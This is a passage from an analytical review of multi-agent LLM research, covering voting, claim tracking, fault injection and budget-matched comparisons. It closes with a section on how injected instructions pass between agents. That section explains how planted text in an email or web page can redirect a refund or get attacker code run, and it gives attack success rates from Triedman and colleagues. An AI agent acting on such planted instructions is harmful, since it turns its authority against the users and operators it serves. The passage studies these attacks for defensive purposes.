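When no program can check an answer, a system can ask several times and compare the answers. This works best when each step is small enough to make the answers easy to compare. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received the current position and a description of the puzzle-solving method, and returned one move. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, treating these as signs of confusion, and completed the puzzle without a mistake.

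Their voting rule keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, each vote is independent, and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

At 99% accuracy per vote, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million steps, so the system solves the whole puzzle about 34% of the time. Requiring a lead of four raises this to about 99% and takes roughly four calls per step. Without voting, the chance of solving the puzzle would be practically zero.

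The weakness of voting is that it assumes votes are independent. If the model preferred the wrong answer on just one step in 10,000, the puzzle would contain about 100 such steps. The wrong answer would usually win the vote on those steps, so voting would make failure more certain. Voting therefore removes random errors but reinforces shared ones. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes giving more weight to agents that appear more credible, which helps only if those agents are also more accurate.

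In the shop, three readings of the lamp email would probably correct an occasional misread figure, but they would help less if the email were ambiguous. The Towers of Hanoi also has a known method and one correct next move at each point, and few office tasks divide into such clear steps.

### Tracking where a claim came from

Xie and colleagues try to stop a false claim while it is moving between agents. They represent a system as a dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from one agent to another if the second reads the first one's output. For a single false claim, *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* relies on it in round *t*. The probability then changes as follows:

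*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

Here *β* is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from another agent that relies on it, and *δ* is the chance that it later drops the claim. The product runs over all the agents whose output agent *i* reads. An agent is therefore more likely to adopt a claim when it reads it in the output of several agents, even if they all got it from one source.

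While few agents rely on the claim, it tends to grow if

*β* *ρ*(*A*) > *δ*,

that is, if spread outpaces correction. *A* is the table of who reads whom, and *ρ*(*A*), its spectral radius, measures how strongly the connections feed back into each other. For five agents that all read one another, *ρ*(*A*) is 4. For a hub that exchanges messages with four workers, it is 2. In a test with five peers, Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at 0.025, which gives 1.48 against 0.025, far past the threshold. They tracked a meaningless codeword in this test, so the estimates describe copying more than belief.

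The criterion fails for a chain. No output in a chain returns to an earlier agent, so *ρ*(*A*) is 0 and the criterion predicts no growth. Yet in the chain that Xie and colleagues tested, the codeword reached about 92% of the agents. An error can do damage without circulating if each agent passes it to the next. The shop's assistant is a chain, so a low score on this criterion wouldn't show that it is safe. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

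Reviewer agents did not stop a plausible but outdated notice from spreading when it was planted in the instructions of one agent in each of six systems. In five of the systems, every agent came to rely on the notice, and in the sixth 89.2% did. Where an error started made a large difference. In LangGraph, a system with a central supervisor, a false claim spread to all the agents when it started with the supervisor, but the rate was only 9.7% when it started with a worker.

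One defence is a layer of software between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims, which also stores where each claim came from. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence. The remaining claims are uncertain, and how the layer treats them depends on the mode. "Speed" forwards them with a warning, "Balanced" verifies those from influential agents such as summarizers, and "Strict" verifies them all.

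The table gives averages over three systems and three ways of presenting the false claim. The AGrail guard checks whole messages, and the control-flow guard checks which agent may act next.

| Defence | Final result free of the claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
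| Claim tracking, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracking, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim tracking, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

AGrail and the control-flow guard kept the false claim out of most final results but rarely left a usable result, which shows why false rejections matter. Claim tracking did much better on both measures, and its cheapest mode achieved most of the gain.

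The paper's headline figure of "at least 89%" is the average for each mode. In the worst single setting, LangGraph in Speed mode with the claim presented as a routine instruction, the layer kept the final result clean in only 58.3% of runs. The verification step also relied on a knowledge base the researchers built themselves, and a company would need an equally good one for its own work.

Detecting errors barely helped unless the layer could also block them. With blocking switched off, only 3.1% of final results were free of the claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and the system used nearly five times as many tokens. A monitor that logged a warning but let the refund go out would probably do little for the shop.

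Choosing a model for the comparison involves the same trade-off as the refund check. A small classifier, DeBERTa-v3-small, accepted 2.3% of unsupported claims, while GPT-4o-mini accepted 20.5%. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate overall, at 78.8% against 71.2%, but Xie and colleagues used the small classifier. An unnecessary verification uses some tokens, whereas a false claim in the confirmed record can mislead every later comparison.

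### Planting faults to find the weak points

Builders can also introduce faults deliberately and watch what happens, a method called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe for builders to wait for them in a live system. The test shows where a check would help, much as REPA did when it selected an agent to repair, but it doesn't stop errors.

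In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three systems by rewriting instructions, altering agents' outputs or misdirecting messages. They tested each system with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code through a fixed sequence of roles, and its agents share a pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends faulty answers back for repair. In Camel, two agents talk to each other while shopping on a simulated website. Of the tasks a system solves when no fault is injected, the score is the share it still solves with one. Each range below covers the two models.

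| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | over 89% | not tested |
| Confused roles | 24–32% | 79–91% | 61–70% |
| Contradictory or vague user request | 0–14% | 17–41% | 2–13% |
| Instruction to trust other agents blindly | 0% | 6–71% | 0% |

Table-Critic's repair loop did well when its judge could recognize a bad result. A faulty user request was much harder for every system to handle, because the agents had no correct version of the task to compare it with. MetaGPT kept over 90% of its successes when information went missing from a message, because later agents could find it in the shared pool. It kept over 93% when messages were duplicated or misdirected, because ordinary code filtered them out.

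These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the arrangement, because each system did a different kind of task. Camel's scores are especially hard to interpret because, with GPT-5, it solved only 37.8% of its tasks even when no fault was present, and Jia and colleagues ran each task once. Some of those successes were probably lucky and would have failed on a second run anyway. Chance may therefore explain much of Camel's score of about 67% after losing information.

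*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides somewhat broader evidence, from six systems on four tasks. Making agents faulty reduced performance by 5.5% in a hierarchy where one agent directed two others that could talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other structures. In the best case, letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector to correct messages recovered 96.4% of the errors.

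A stronger model helped against some faults in *MAS-FIRE* and hurt against others. When MetaGPT's agents received false facts, GPT-5 preserved 45.34% of successes and DeepSeek-V3 23.29%. But when Table-Critic's judge was told to trust the other agents unconditionally, GPT-5 preserved 6.32% and DeepSeek-V3 70.61%. GPT-5 followed the instruction and approved the errors, whereas DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the work.

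A builder who tells a reviewer that "the researcher has already verified the account details" may unintentionally stop it from checking them. This is a good reason to examine what a reviewer's instructions tell it to assume. Choosing a weaker judge is a poor solution, since a model that ignores bad instructions may also ignore good ones.

### Work without a decisive test

All four methods need a way to recognize a correct result. Lean needs a precise statement to prove, voting needs answers that a program can compare, and claim tracking needs a reliable record. The fault-injection experiments by Jia and colleagues also relied on tasks with known answers or automatic scoring to count successes.

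Most work has no test of this kind that is both easy to run and decisive. *FLARE* (2026) points out that multi-agent systems usually lack even a written specification to test against, because the description of what each agent should do is scattered across prompts, code comments and configuration files. A company can write a specification, but for a market analysis or a reply to an angry customer, it will still include requirements such as "accurate" and "appropriate" that no program can verify.

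Even when code can't check a whole task, builders can often make part of it testable. For example, a shop's code can calculate the price of a lamp, but it can't decide whether a customer who writes that the second lamp "isn't right either" is asking for a refund. A person or another model has to judge that, and the other model may misread the message in the same way as the model it is checking.

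## Do several agents beat one when both have the same budget?

Checks, votes and extra agents all use computation that a single agent could have used to think for longer. A multi-agent system with four times as many tokens as a single agent might do better even if dividing the work contributed nothing. A budget-matched comparison removes that advantage by giving both systems the same amount of computation.

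Kim and colleagues ran the most comprehensive comparison of this kind, published in December 2025 and later extended to 260 configurations. Each configuration combined one model, one benchmark and one of five arrangements, from a single agent to a hybrid. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. On each benchmark, every configuration had the same instructions and tools, and a budget that averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

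The first column of figures below gives the share of tasks a single agent completed, averaged over the models. The other columns show how much higher or lower the multi-agent success rate was, relative to the single agent's.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent workers | Central orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analyst questions) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
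| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

These are relative changes. The 80.8% gain means that success on the finance tasks rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points. The 70.0% loss means a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%.

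The average change across all benchmarks and multi-agent arrangements was −0.3%, mostly because two extreme benchmarks cancel each other out. Removing Finance Agent would lower the average to about −15%, and removing PlanCraft would raise it to about +10%. Because the average depends so heavily on the choice of benchmarks, it is a poor guide to any particular task. Xin Liu, one of the paper's authors, told VentureBeat that companies should invest in both kinds of system, since tasks that divide naturally still gain from several agents (*Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI*).

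### Why finance gained and crafting lost

Kim and colleagues print excerpts from runs on the two extreme benchmarks. In PlanCraft, a single agent makes a diorite wall in three steps. It looks up the recipe, moves six diorite blocks into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The orchestrated system has one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. But the lookup is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent does anything useful while the other two use up tokens on messages.

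In the finance example, which concerns a merger, a single agent searches the news and then the company's filings, but after seven turns it still hasn't covered enough of the topic. The orchestrated system assigns one agent to the news and regulatory material, one to the filings and one to the likely effects on operations. No agent has to wait for another's results, and the orchestrator combines their findings.

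Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether the parts of a task can proceed independently. Difficulty alone doesn't explain it, because Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) have almost the same score on their complexity scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Their explanation is plausible, but they have no separate measure of independence, and their complexity score partly reflects how badly multi-agent systems did on each benchmark. The explanation was fitted to these two results after the fact and hasn't yet predicted a new one. If it's right, the shop's refund assistant looks more like PlanCraft, since an agent has to look up the order before it can pay the refund.

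The budgets also may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched both the tokens and the maximum number of steps, but their appendix allows a single agent 10 steps per task, while three subagents taking three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. In practice, the single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the orchestrated system 27.7. The two had similar overall success rates, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per token, which implies that the orchestrated system used about three times as many tokens.

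Any such imbalance favours the multi-agent systems, so it is unlikely to explain their losses on PlanCraft. Some of their gain on finance may come from doing more searching.

### What the 17-fold error amplification measures

The most quoted numbers from this study are its error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent workers and 4.4 for an orchestrated system. Kim and colleagues estimate them from the tokens in the record of each run to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, which they call trace-level amplification. The factors are easy to misread as ratios of failed tasks.

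They also define a task-level version:

*A* = *E*(multi-agent) / *E*(single agent),

where *E* is the share of tasks a system fails. The pooled results give the following values.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks failed | Task-level ratio | Trace-level estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.466 | 0.534 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent workers | 0.370 | 0.630 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Central orchestrator | 0.463 | 0.537 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
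| Peers | 0.477 | 0.523 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 0.452 | 0.548 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent workers fail 18% more tasks than a single agent (0.630/0.534 = 1.18). With an orchestrator, the system fails about as many as a single agent (0.537/0.534 = 1.01). Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for task-level amplification, slightly above most of these pooled values.

Task failure rates could not produce a ratio of 17.2, because the single agent fails 53.4% of tasks and a system that failed every task would reach only 1.87. The peers have a trace-level estimate of 7.8 but fail slightly fewer tasks than the single agent.

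Amplification also did little to explain which configurations succeeded. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts success from the model's general capability, the numbers of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. The coefficient on error amplification was 0.014, statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.658). Its interaction with single-agent success was significant, which suggests that amplification might do more harm where one agent is already strong. These estimates rest on few distinct amplification values, though, because Kim and colleagues used just one value per arrangement for all six benchmarks.

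The orchestrator appears to reduce some kinds of mistake. In Kim and colleagues' breakdown, agents left out information they had already established in 15.8 to 25.2% of cases at baseline, compared with 8.3% with an orchestrator. In the hybrid arrangement, however, agents misunderstood messages or clashed over tasks in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% under the orchestrator.

### Where the 45% threshold comes from

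Another widely quoted result is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. It comes from two terms in the regression. Let *a* be the number of agents, on a logarithmic scale, and *z* the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The two terms add up to

0.040*a* − 0.236*az* = *a*(0.040 − 0.236*z*).

Adding agents helps when the bracket is positive and hurts when it is negative. The bracket is zero at *z* = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. That looks slightly low, because a positive *z* should lie above the pooled single-agent average of 46.6%. The statistical uncertainty is much larger than this discrepancy. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which by itself could put the zero point anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations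 below the average to 0.66 above it.

Kim and colleagues checked the regression in two ways. The first check accounts for the tendency of results on the same benchmark to rise and fall together, since the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks. The second accounts for testing 19 coefficients at once, when a few would look significant by chance. The table shows the p-values, for which the usual cut-off is 0.05.

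| Term | Uncorrected | Allowing for shared benchmarks | Allowing for 19 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent success | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Single-agent success × number of agents | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | 0.002 | 0.205 | 0.026 |

The threshold depends on the middle row, which fails both checks. Kim and colleagues say that both checks confirm their finding of diminishing returns above 45%, but the p-values they cite, 0.004 and 0.018, belong to the top row. The positive coefficient in that row means that configurations do better on tasks where a single agent also does better, which is unsurprising and isn't evidence that the benefit of extra agents runs out.

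The bottom row is their basis for concluding that coordination hurts performance most on tasks with many tools. That result passes only one check, and its negative sign is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Single agents have the highest efficiency scores, so a negative coefficient, taken at face value, means that they do worse relative to multi-agent systems as the number of tools grows.

In a direct test on 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, the 45% rule correctly predicted 15 times whether the best of four multi-agent arrangements would beat the single agent. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench, which scored 65% alone and 70% with peers. But each score comes from only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 points. When bad luck makes a single agent's score too low, the best of four other scores will probably beat it, so some of the gains below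 the threshold would appear by chance. The losses above the threshold are better evidence, because the multi-agent side had four chances to win.

The regression also reportedly predicts the best arrangement 87% of the time, but that figure is for held-out configurations from the same benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three, and the hybrid wasn't the best for any of them. The results give some support to the idea that weaker single agents gain more, but very little to a cut-off at 45%. GPT-5.2 rose from 45% alone to 48% with its best arrangement, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%.

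### A theoretical case for one agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a result in information theory called the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that agents write from *C* and pass on. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

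where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarizes.

The lowest achievable error rate from *C* is therefore no higher than the lowest from *M*. An agent that has *C* could write *M* itself and then answer exactly as the receiving agent would. In the shop, an agent that has the customer's email can do anything the actor could do with a forty-word note about it.

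This holds only if the single agent uses its context perfectly, which models don't do. It also assumes that everything the other agents know comes from *C*. If three subagents each read a hundred documents that wouldn't all fit in one context, the inequality doesn't apply. Writing *M* also takes tokens, which the proof doesn't count.

Tran and Kiela tested the idea on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, using Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They limited the tokens each system could use for thinking. The table gives the accuracy of the single agent and three of the five multi-agent designs, averaged over models and question sets. In the sequential design, agents work through a plan one step at a time. In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one of the answers.

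| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens is too small for any system to reason usefully. From 500 tokens upward, the single agent is the most accurate on average, most clearly around 1,000, but its accuracy then levels off and debate and the ensemble nearly catch up. Some individual results differ from the average. On the harder question set at 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% with debate, compared with 41.9% alone, or 45.5% alone with a prompt that encouraged longer thinking.

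The token limits were equal, but actual use sometimes differed. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly 220 to 290 as a single agent and 480 to 570 in the sequential design. The single agent still did better on the harder questions. It was right and the sequential system wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse was true of 72. In 23 of those 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the sequential system's reasoning but was dropped before the end.

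The theory predicts that several agents become more competitive when one agent can't use its context well. To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the input to Qwen3-30B in four ways. The sequential system beat the single agent when they replaced 70% of the words with random ones or with blanks. The single agent generally kept its lead when they deleted words or added irrelevant sentences. Several agents may therefore help more with misleading or corrupted material than with material that is only long.

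None of these systems used tools, so the results provide little evidence about agents that search or act. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a similar result in programming, where two models working together did worse than one alone.

### A test in customer service

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) is the study closest to the shop's situation. It tests whether the 45% rule holds when an agent has to talk to a customer, who supplies information bit by bit. Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 conversations on airline, retail and telecom task sets. GPT-5.2 played the customer, and six smaller models from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family served as the agents.

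The multi-agent system had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that had sole access to the tools, and a policy advisor. All three ran on the same model and shared one token budget. Yang and Shi set the limit at four times the 75th percentile of single-agent token use, which no single-agent conversation in their calibration runs would have reached. This was larger than an equal budget.

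The multi-agent system still did worse, by an average of 28 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 44). It lost in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task set that passed the study's basic technical checks, and tied in the other. In the most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on telecom fell from 91.3% to 10.7%.

The 45% rule correctly predicts that several agents do worse where a single agent was strong, but a rule that always favours a single agent would predict the same losses. The two rules differ where the single agent is weak, because there the 45% rule predicts a gain from using several. Two combinations were clearly below 45%, and a third was too close to 45% to classify.

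| Task set and model | Single agent | Change with the limit | Change without a limit | Tokens without a limit, against one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, GPT-5-nano | 32.7% | −13.3 points | −10.0 points | 2.6 times |
| Telecom, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | −22.0 points | +0.7 points | 5.5 times |
| Airline, GPT-5-nano | 42.7% | +2.7 points | +1.3 points | 2.7 times |

Only one comparison in the study showed a clear gain. When Yang and Shi had GPT-4.1 play the customer instead, the multi-agent system beat the single agent by 10 points on the airline tasks with GPT-5-nano. They ran many comparisons, so this gain could be luck, but it suggests that the choice of simulated customer affects the result.

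It is not yet known whether the benefit shrinks as models improve. Yang and Shi point out that comparing a gain with the single-agent score used to calculate it automatically produces a downward slope, because a single-agent score that is high by chance makes the gain smaller. They avoided this by rating each model on the other two task sets. The resulting slope was negative, but its interval included both a steep decline and an increase.

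About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the multi-agent system ran out of tokens. The multi-agent system also failed to make a required change more often than the single agent did, in 268 conversations against 126. The designers divided the work to prevent wrong changes to the database, but this made no detectable difference, with 43 cases for the multi-agent system and 55 for the single agent in 1,950 conversations each.

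The main reason for caution is a flaw in the multi-agent system. Only the database agent saw the tool schemas, which describe the available tools and their inputs, so the orchestrator planned without them. As a result, the database agent carried out just 25% of the orchestrator's orders for database changes exactly as written, while Yang and Shi had decided in advance that a valid test required 90%. Another 13% of the orders named a tool that didn't exist, and 41% led to a refusal or a different action. When Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the schemas in a trial of 15 conversations, the database agent carried out 72% of the orders exactly as written, but they didn't repeat the full study with this fix.

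Yang and Shi also gave a single agent the same cycle of planning and reviewing under the same token limit. On the telecom tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it succeeded in 36.0% of conversations, compared with 12.0% for the multi-agent system and 34.0% for the ordinary single agent, so the planning routine did not cause the multi-agent system's loss. But this agent could see the tool schemas and the multi-agent planner could not, so the loss could come from dividing the work or from hiding the tools from the planner. A multi-agent system with a better-informed orchestrator would probably lose less than 28 points, but nobody has measured how much less.

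### When a group can win

The best-known evidence for several agents is Anthropic's 2025 research system. Yang and Shi cite it as one of the industry reports of large gains from systems that use many times as many tokens as a single agent. Kim and colleagues report that it uses 15 times as many tokens, a figure Anthropic gives relative to an ordinary chat. Anthropic did not compare the systems at equal budgets, and according to Tran and Kiela, it attributes much of the advantage to the extra computation.

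The gain can still be worth having if a single agent can't turn more tokens into better answers. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens added less than a percentage point to the single agent's average accuracy and almost nine points to the ensemble's. The ensemble only caught up with the single agent, but it was still improving when the single agent had stopped. Open-ended research also resembles the finance tasks, since several searches can run in parallel.

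*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) derives when a group should beat one agent at the same fixed budget. It considers questions with two possible answers and measures each agent by its edge, meaning how much better it does than a coin flip. An agent with budget *x* has an edge of about *kx*^β, where β describes how quickly the edge grows with budget. The agents vote in small groups, each group's answer counts as one vote in the next round, and so on. Combining *N* agents this way multiplies the edge by about *N*^*s*, where *s* describes how well the organization combines votes.

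If the agents split a total budget *B* equally and messages cost nothing, the group's edge is

*N*^*s* · *k*(*B*/*N*)^β = *kB*^β · *N*^(*s* − β).

More agents help exactly when *s* is greater than β, meaning that combining votes improves accuracy faster than letting one agent think for longer. The formula applies while the edge is small, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

In a group of three agents whose errors are independent and whose votes all arrive intact, a majority vote multiplies a small edge by 1.5, which gives *s* = 0.37. If β is 0.3, meaning that doubling an agent's budget raises its edge by about 23%, the group beats a single agent with the same total budget. At the same β, the single agent wins if all three agents are right or wrong together half the time, because the vote then multiplies the edge by only 1.25 and *s* falls to 0.20. Even with independent errors, if more than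 one vote in six flips on the way, the edge shrinks at every level and the final answer approaches a coin flip.

The theory helps explain why the ensemble caught up in Tran and Kiela's experiment. Once a single agent's accuracy levels off, β is close to zero, and almost any organization that improves on its members will eventually overtake that agent. Liu and colleagues tested their boundaries only in simulations that share the theory's assumptions. The theory also assumes that all agents attempt the same question, so it doesn't cover the finance tasks, where each agent did a different part of the work.

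### How cost grows with the number of agents

Adding agents makes a system more expensive faster than it makes it larger. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of reasoning turns *T* to the number of agents *n*:

*T* = 2.72 (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

This gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. Kim and colleagues conclude that if more than three or four agents share a fixed budget, each gets too little of it for reasoning.

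Their main experiments used teams of about that size, so the figures for six and ten agents are extrapolations. A separate test with up to nine agents gave a less definite limit. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when its agents worked as peers.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested up to 32 agents on eight web programming tasks, all with the same Kimi K2 model. The total number of tokens rose with every increase in the number of agents, so a single agent always used the fewest. Tokens per agent fell at first, were lowest at around eight agents (six for a cinema booking site), and then rose. Wu, Liang and Hu call this low point the optimum, but it would only identify the best number of agents if each agent contributed the same amount of useful work. Tokens per agent also doesn't measure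 the quality of the result.

One reason for the growth is that the number of possible conversations rises much faster than the number of agents. Eight agents can form 28 pairs, and 32 can form 496. An orchestrator avoids most of these conversations, but it then has to read everything the other agents send it.

### What equal budgets leave out

Token counts don't measure how long a task takes. If a report needs three ten-minute searches and five minutes of writing, one agent takes 35 minutes, while three agents searching at once could finish in little more than 15. Both systems might use the same number of tokens. For a trader or an engineer dealing with an outage, the faster system may be worth more even if it's slightly less accurate. The thousand-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 28.7 hours, and a single agent writing the same text would have needed far longer.

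Several agents aren't always faster, though, because agents that depend on each other's results still have to wait for them. Wu and colleagues designed a system with a coordinator and specialized roles. It used about as many tokens as the multi-agent systems they compared it with, but took longer.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost. In Yang and Shi's pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. They matched the systems only on written tokens, because otherwise the multi-agent system would have used its budget mainly to give each agent its own copy of the instructions. Whoever runs the system still pays for those copies. The multi-agent system cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much as the single agent, including the cost of the simulated customer.

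Using cheaper models for some of the agents could save money. Kim and colleagues tested such mixtures on BrowseComp-Plus. Orchestrated systems that mixed strong and weak models scored an average of 12.6 points lower than those using only the stronger model, but systems of peer agents scored 2 points higher with a mixture.

Some tasks don't fit into one agent's context, but the benchmarks in these studies mostly involve work that a single agent can at least attempt from start to finish. A single agent reviewing ten thousand contracts would have to discard or summarize most of what it had read, losing information much as agents do in a handoff. The theoretical advantage of one agent then largely disappears, and nobody has yet compared one agent with several on the same budget at that scale.

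Accuracy per token also doesn't measure the benefit of privilege separation. Yang and Shi's system had some separation, since only the database agent could change a customer's records. But that agent acted on instructions from the agent talking to the customer, so a customer's words could still influence what it did.

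## How does an injected instruction get from one agent to another?

In the shop's refund assistant, a sentence planted in an email can redirect a refund to a new account, even though the agent that reads emails can't pay anyone and the agent that pays never opens an email. The reader agent only has to list the new account among the customer's requests. It doesn't have to obey the sentence, or copy it word for word as some self-copying injections require. The researcher agent then adds the order number and the amount, so the note that reaches the actor agent is mostly true and written entirely by the shop's own agents.

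The handoffs have removed two possible warning signs. The reader rephrased the sentence, so any odd or pushy wording is gone. The label has also changed, since the reader received the email as outside content but the actor receives the note as its task. Ye and colleagues found that style influences a model even more than labels do, and here both make the instruction look like it came from a fellow agent.

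Sometimes an injection affects the next agent without the instruction itself being passed on. If the planted text makes the reader misreport the amount, the note contains a false statement but no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions would find nothing.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority by someone who lacks that authority. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, apply this idea to multi-agent systems and trace it to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Hardy's example was a compiler with permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. A user with no access to those records gave the billing file's name as the destination for some of the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

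The actor is the shop's deputy. It has permission to pay refunds, and the customer does not. When the actor calls the refund tool, the tool can check that permission but not whether the shop wants the payment.

In systems with an orchestrator, an injected instruction can also act through the reports that agents make about their work, such as error messages and progress updates. Triedman and colleagues distinguish these reports from the content that agents produce. The orchestrator uses the reports to decide which agent to call next, so a web page that can influence a subagent's error report can influence that decision. The orchestrator may then call an agent with far more power than the one that read the page. A builder can't simply remove the orchestrator's ability to act on reports, because the system also needs it to recover from real errors.

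### Instructions that travel in messages

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In the main experiment, a user asked the system to look at a web page containing planted text disguised as a technical status report. The attack succeeded if the system then ran a program that would give an attacker control of the computer. The researchers ran each combination of system and model 60 times, varying the user's wording and the type of false report. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded, with each row's mean in the last column. The bottom row shows how often the systems ran harmful code when the user openly asked for it.

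| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task ledger | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 67% |
| AutoGen, simpler orchestrator | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 70% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 49% |
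| Open request from the user, all systems | 0% | 6% | 37% | 41% | 21% |

The paper reports a lower headline range, 45 to 64%, because it gives averages of 58%, 64% and 58% for the three AutoGen versions. Those averages match its model-by-model results for a different attack, through files on the user's computer, so the two sets of averages were probably swapped. The range calculated from the web results is about 49 to 77%.

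GPT-4o never ran the harmful code when a user asked for it, but ran it in 58 to 90% of the runs with a planted web page. The requests differed because the user named the harmful action, while the agent in the attack ran the code as a step in opening a file or page. That difference is part of the attack, since the handoff hides the code's purpose from the agent that runs it.

Triedman and colleagues also tried three injection texts from earlier research, which succeeded in 0 to 1% of runs. Their own attack fits the usual definition of indirect prompt injection, because text in a web page makes the system do something its user didn't ask for, though they conclude that it is something different. The earlier texts' low success rate probably means that injections work much better against these systems when they target the coordination between agents than when they are written to fool a single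 agent.

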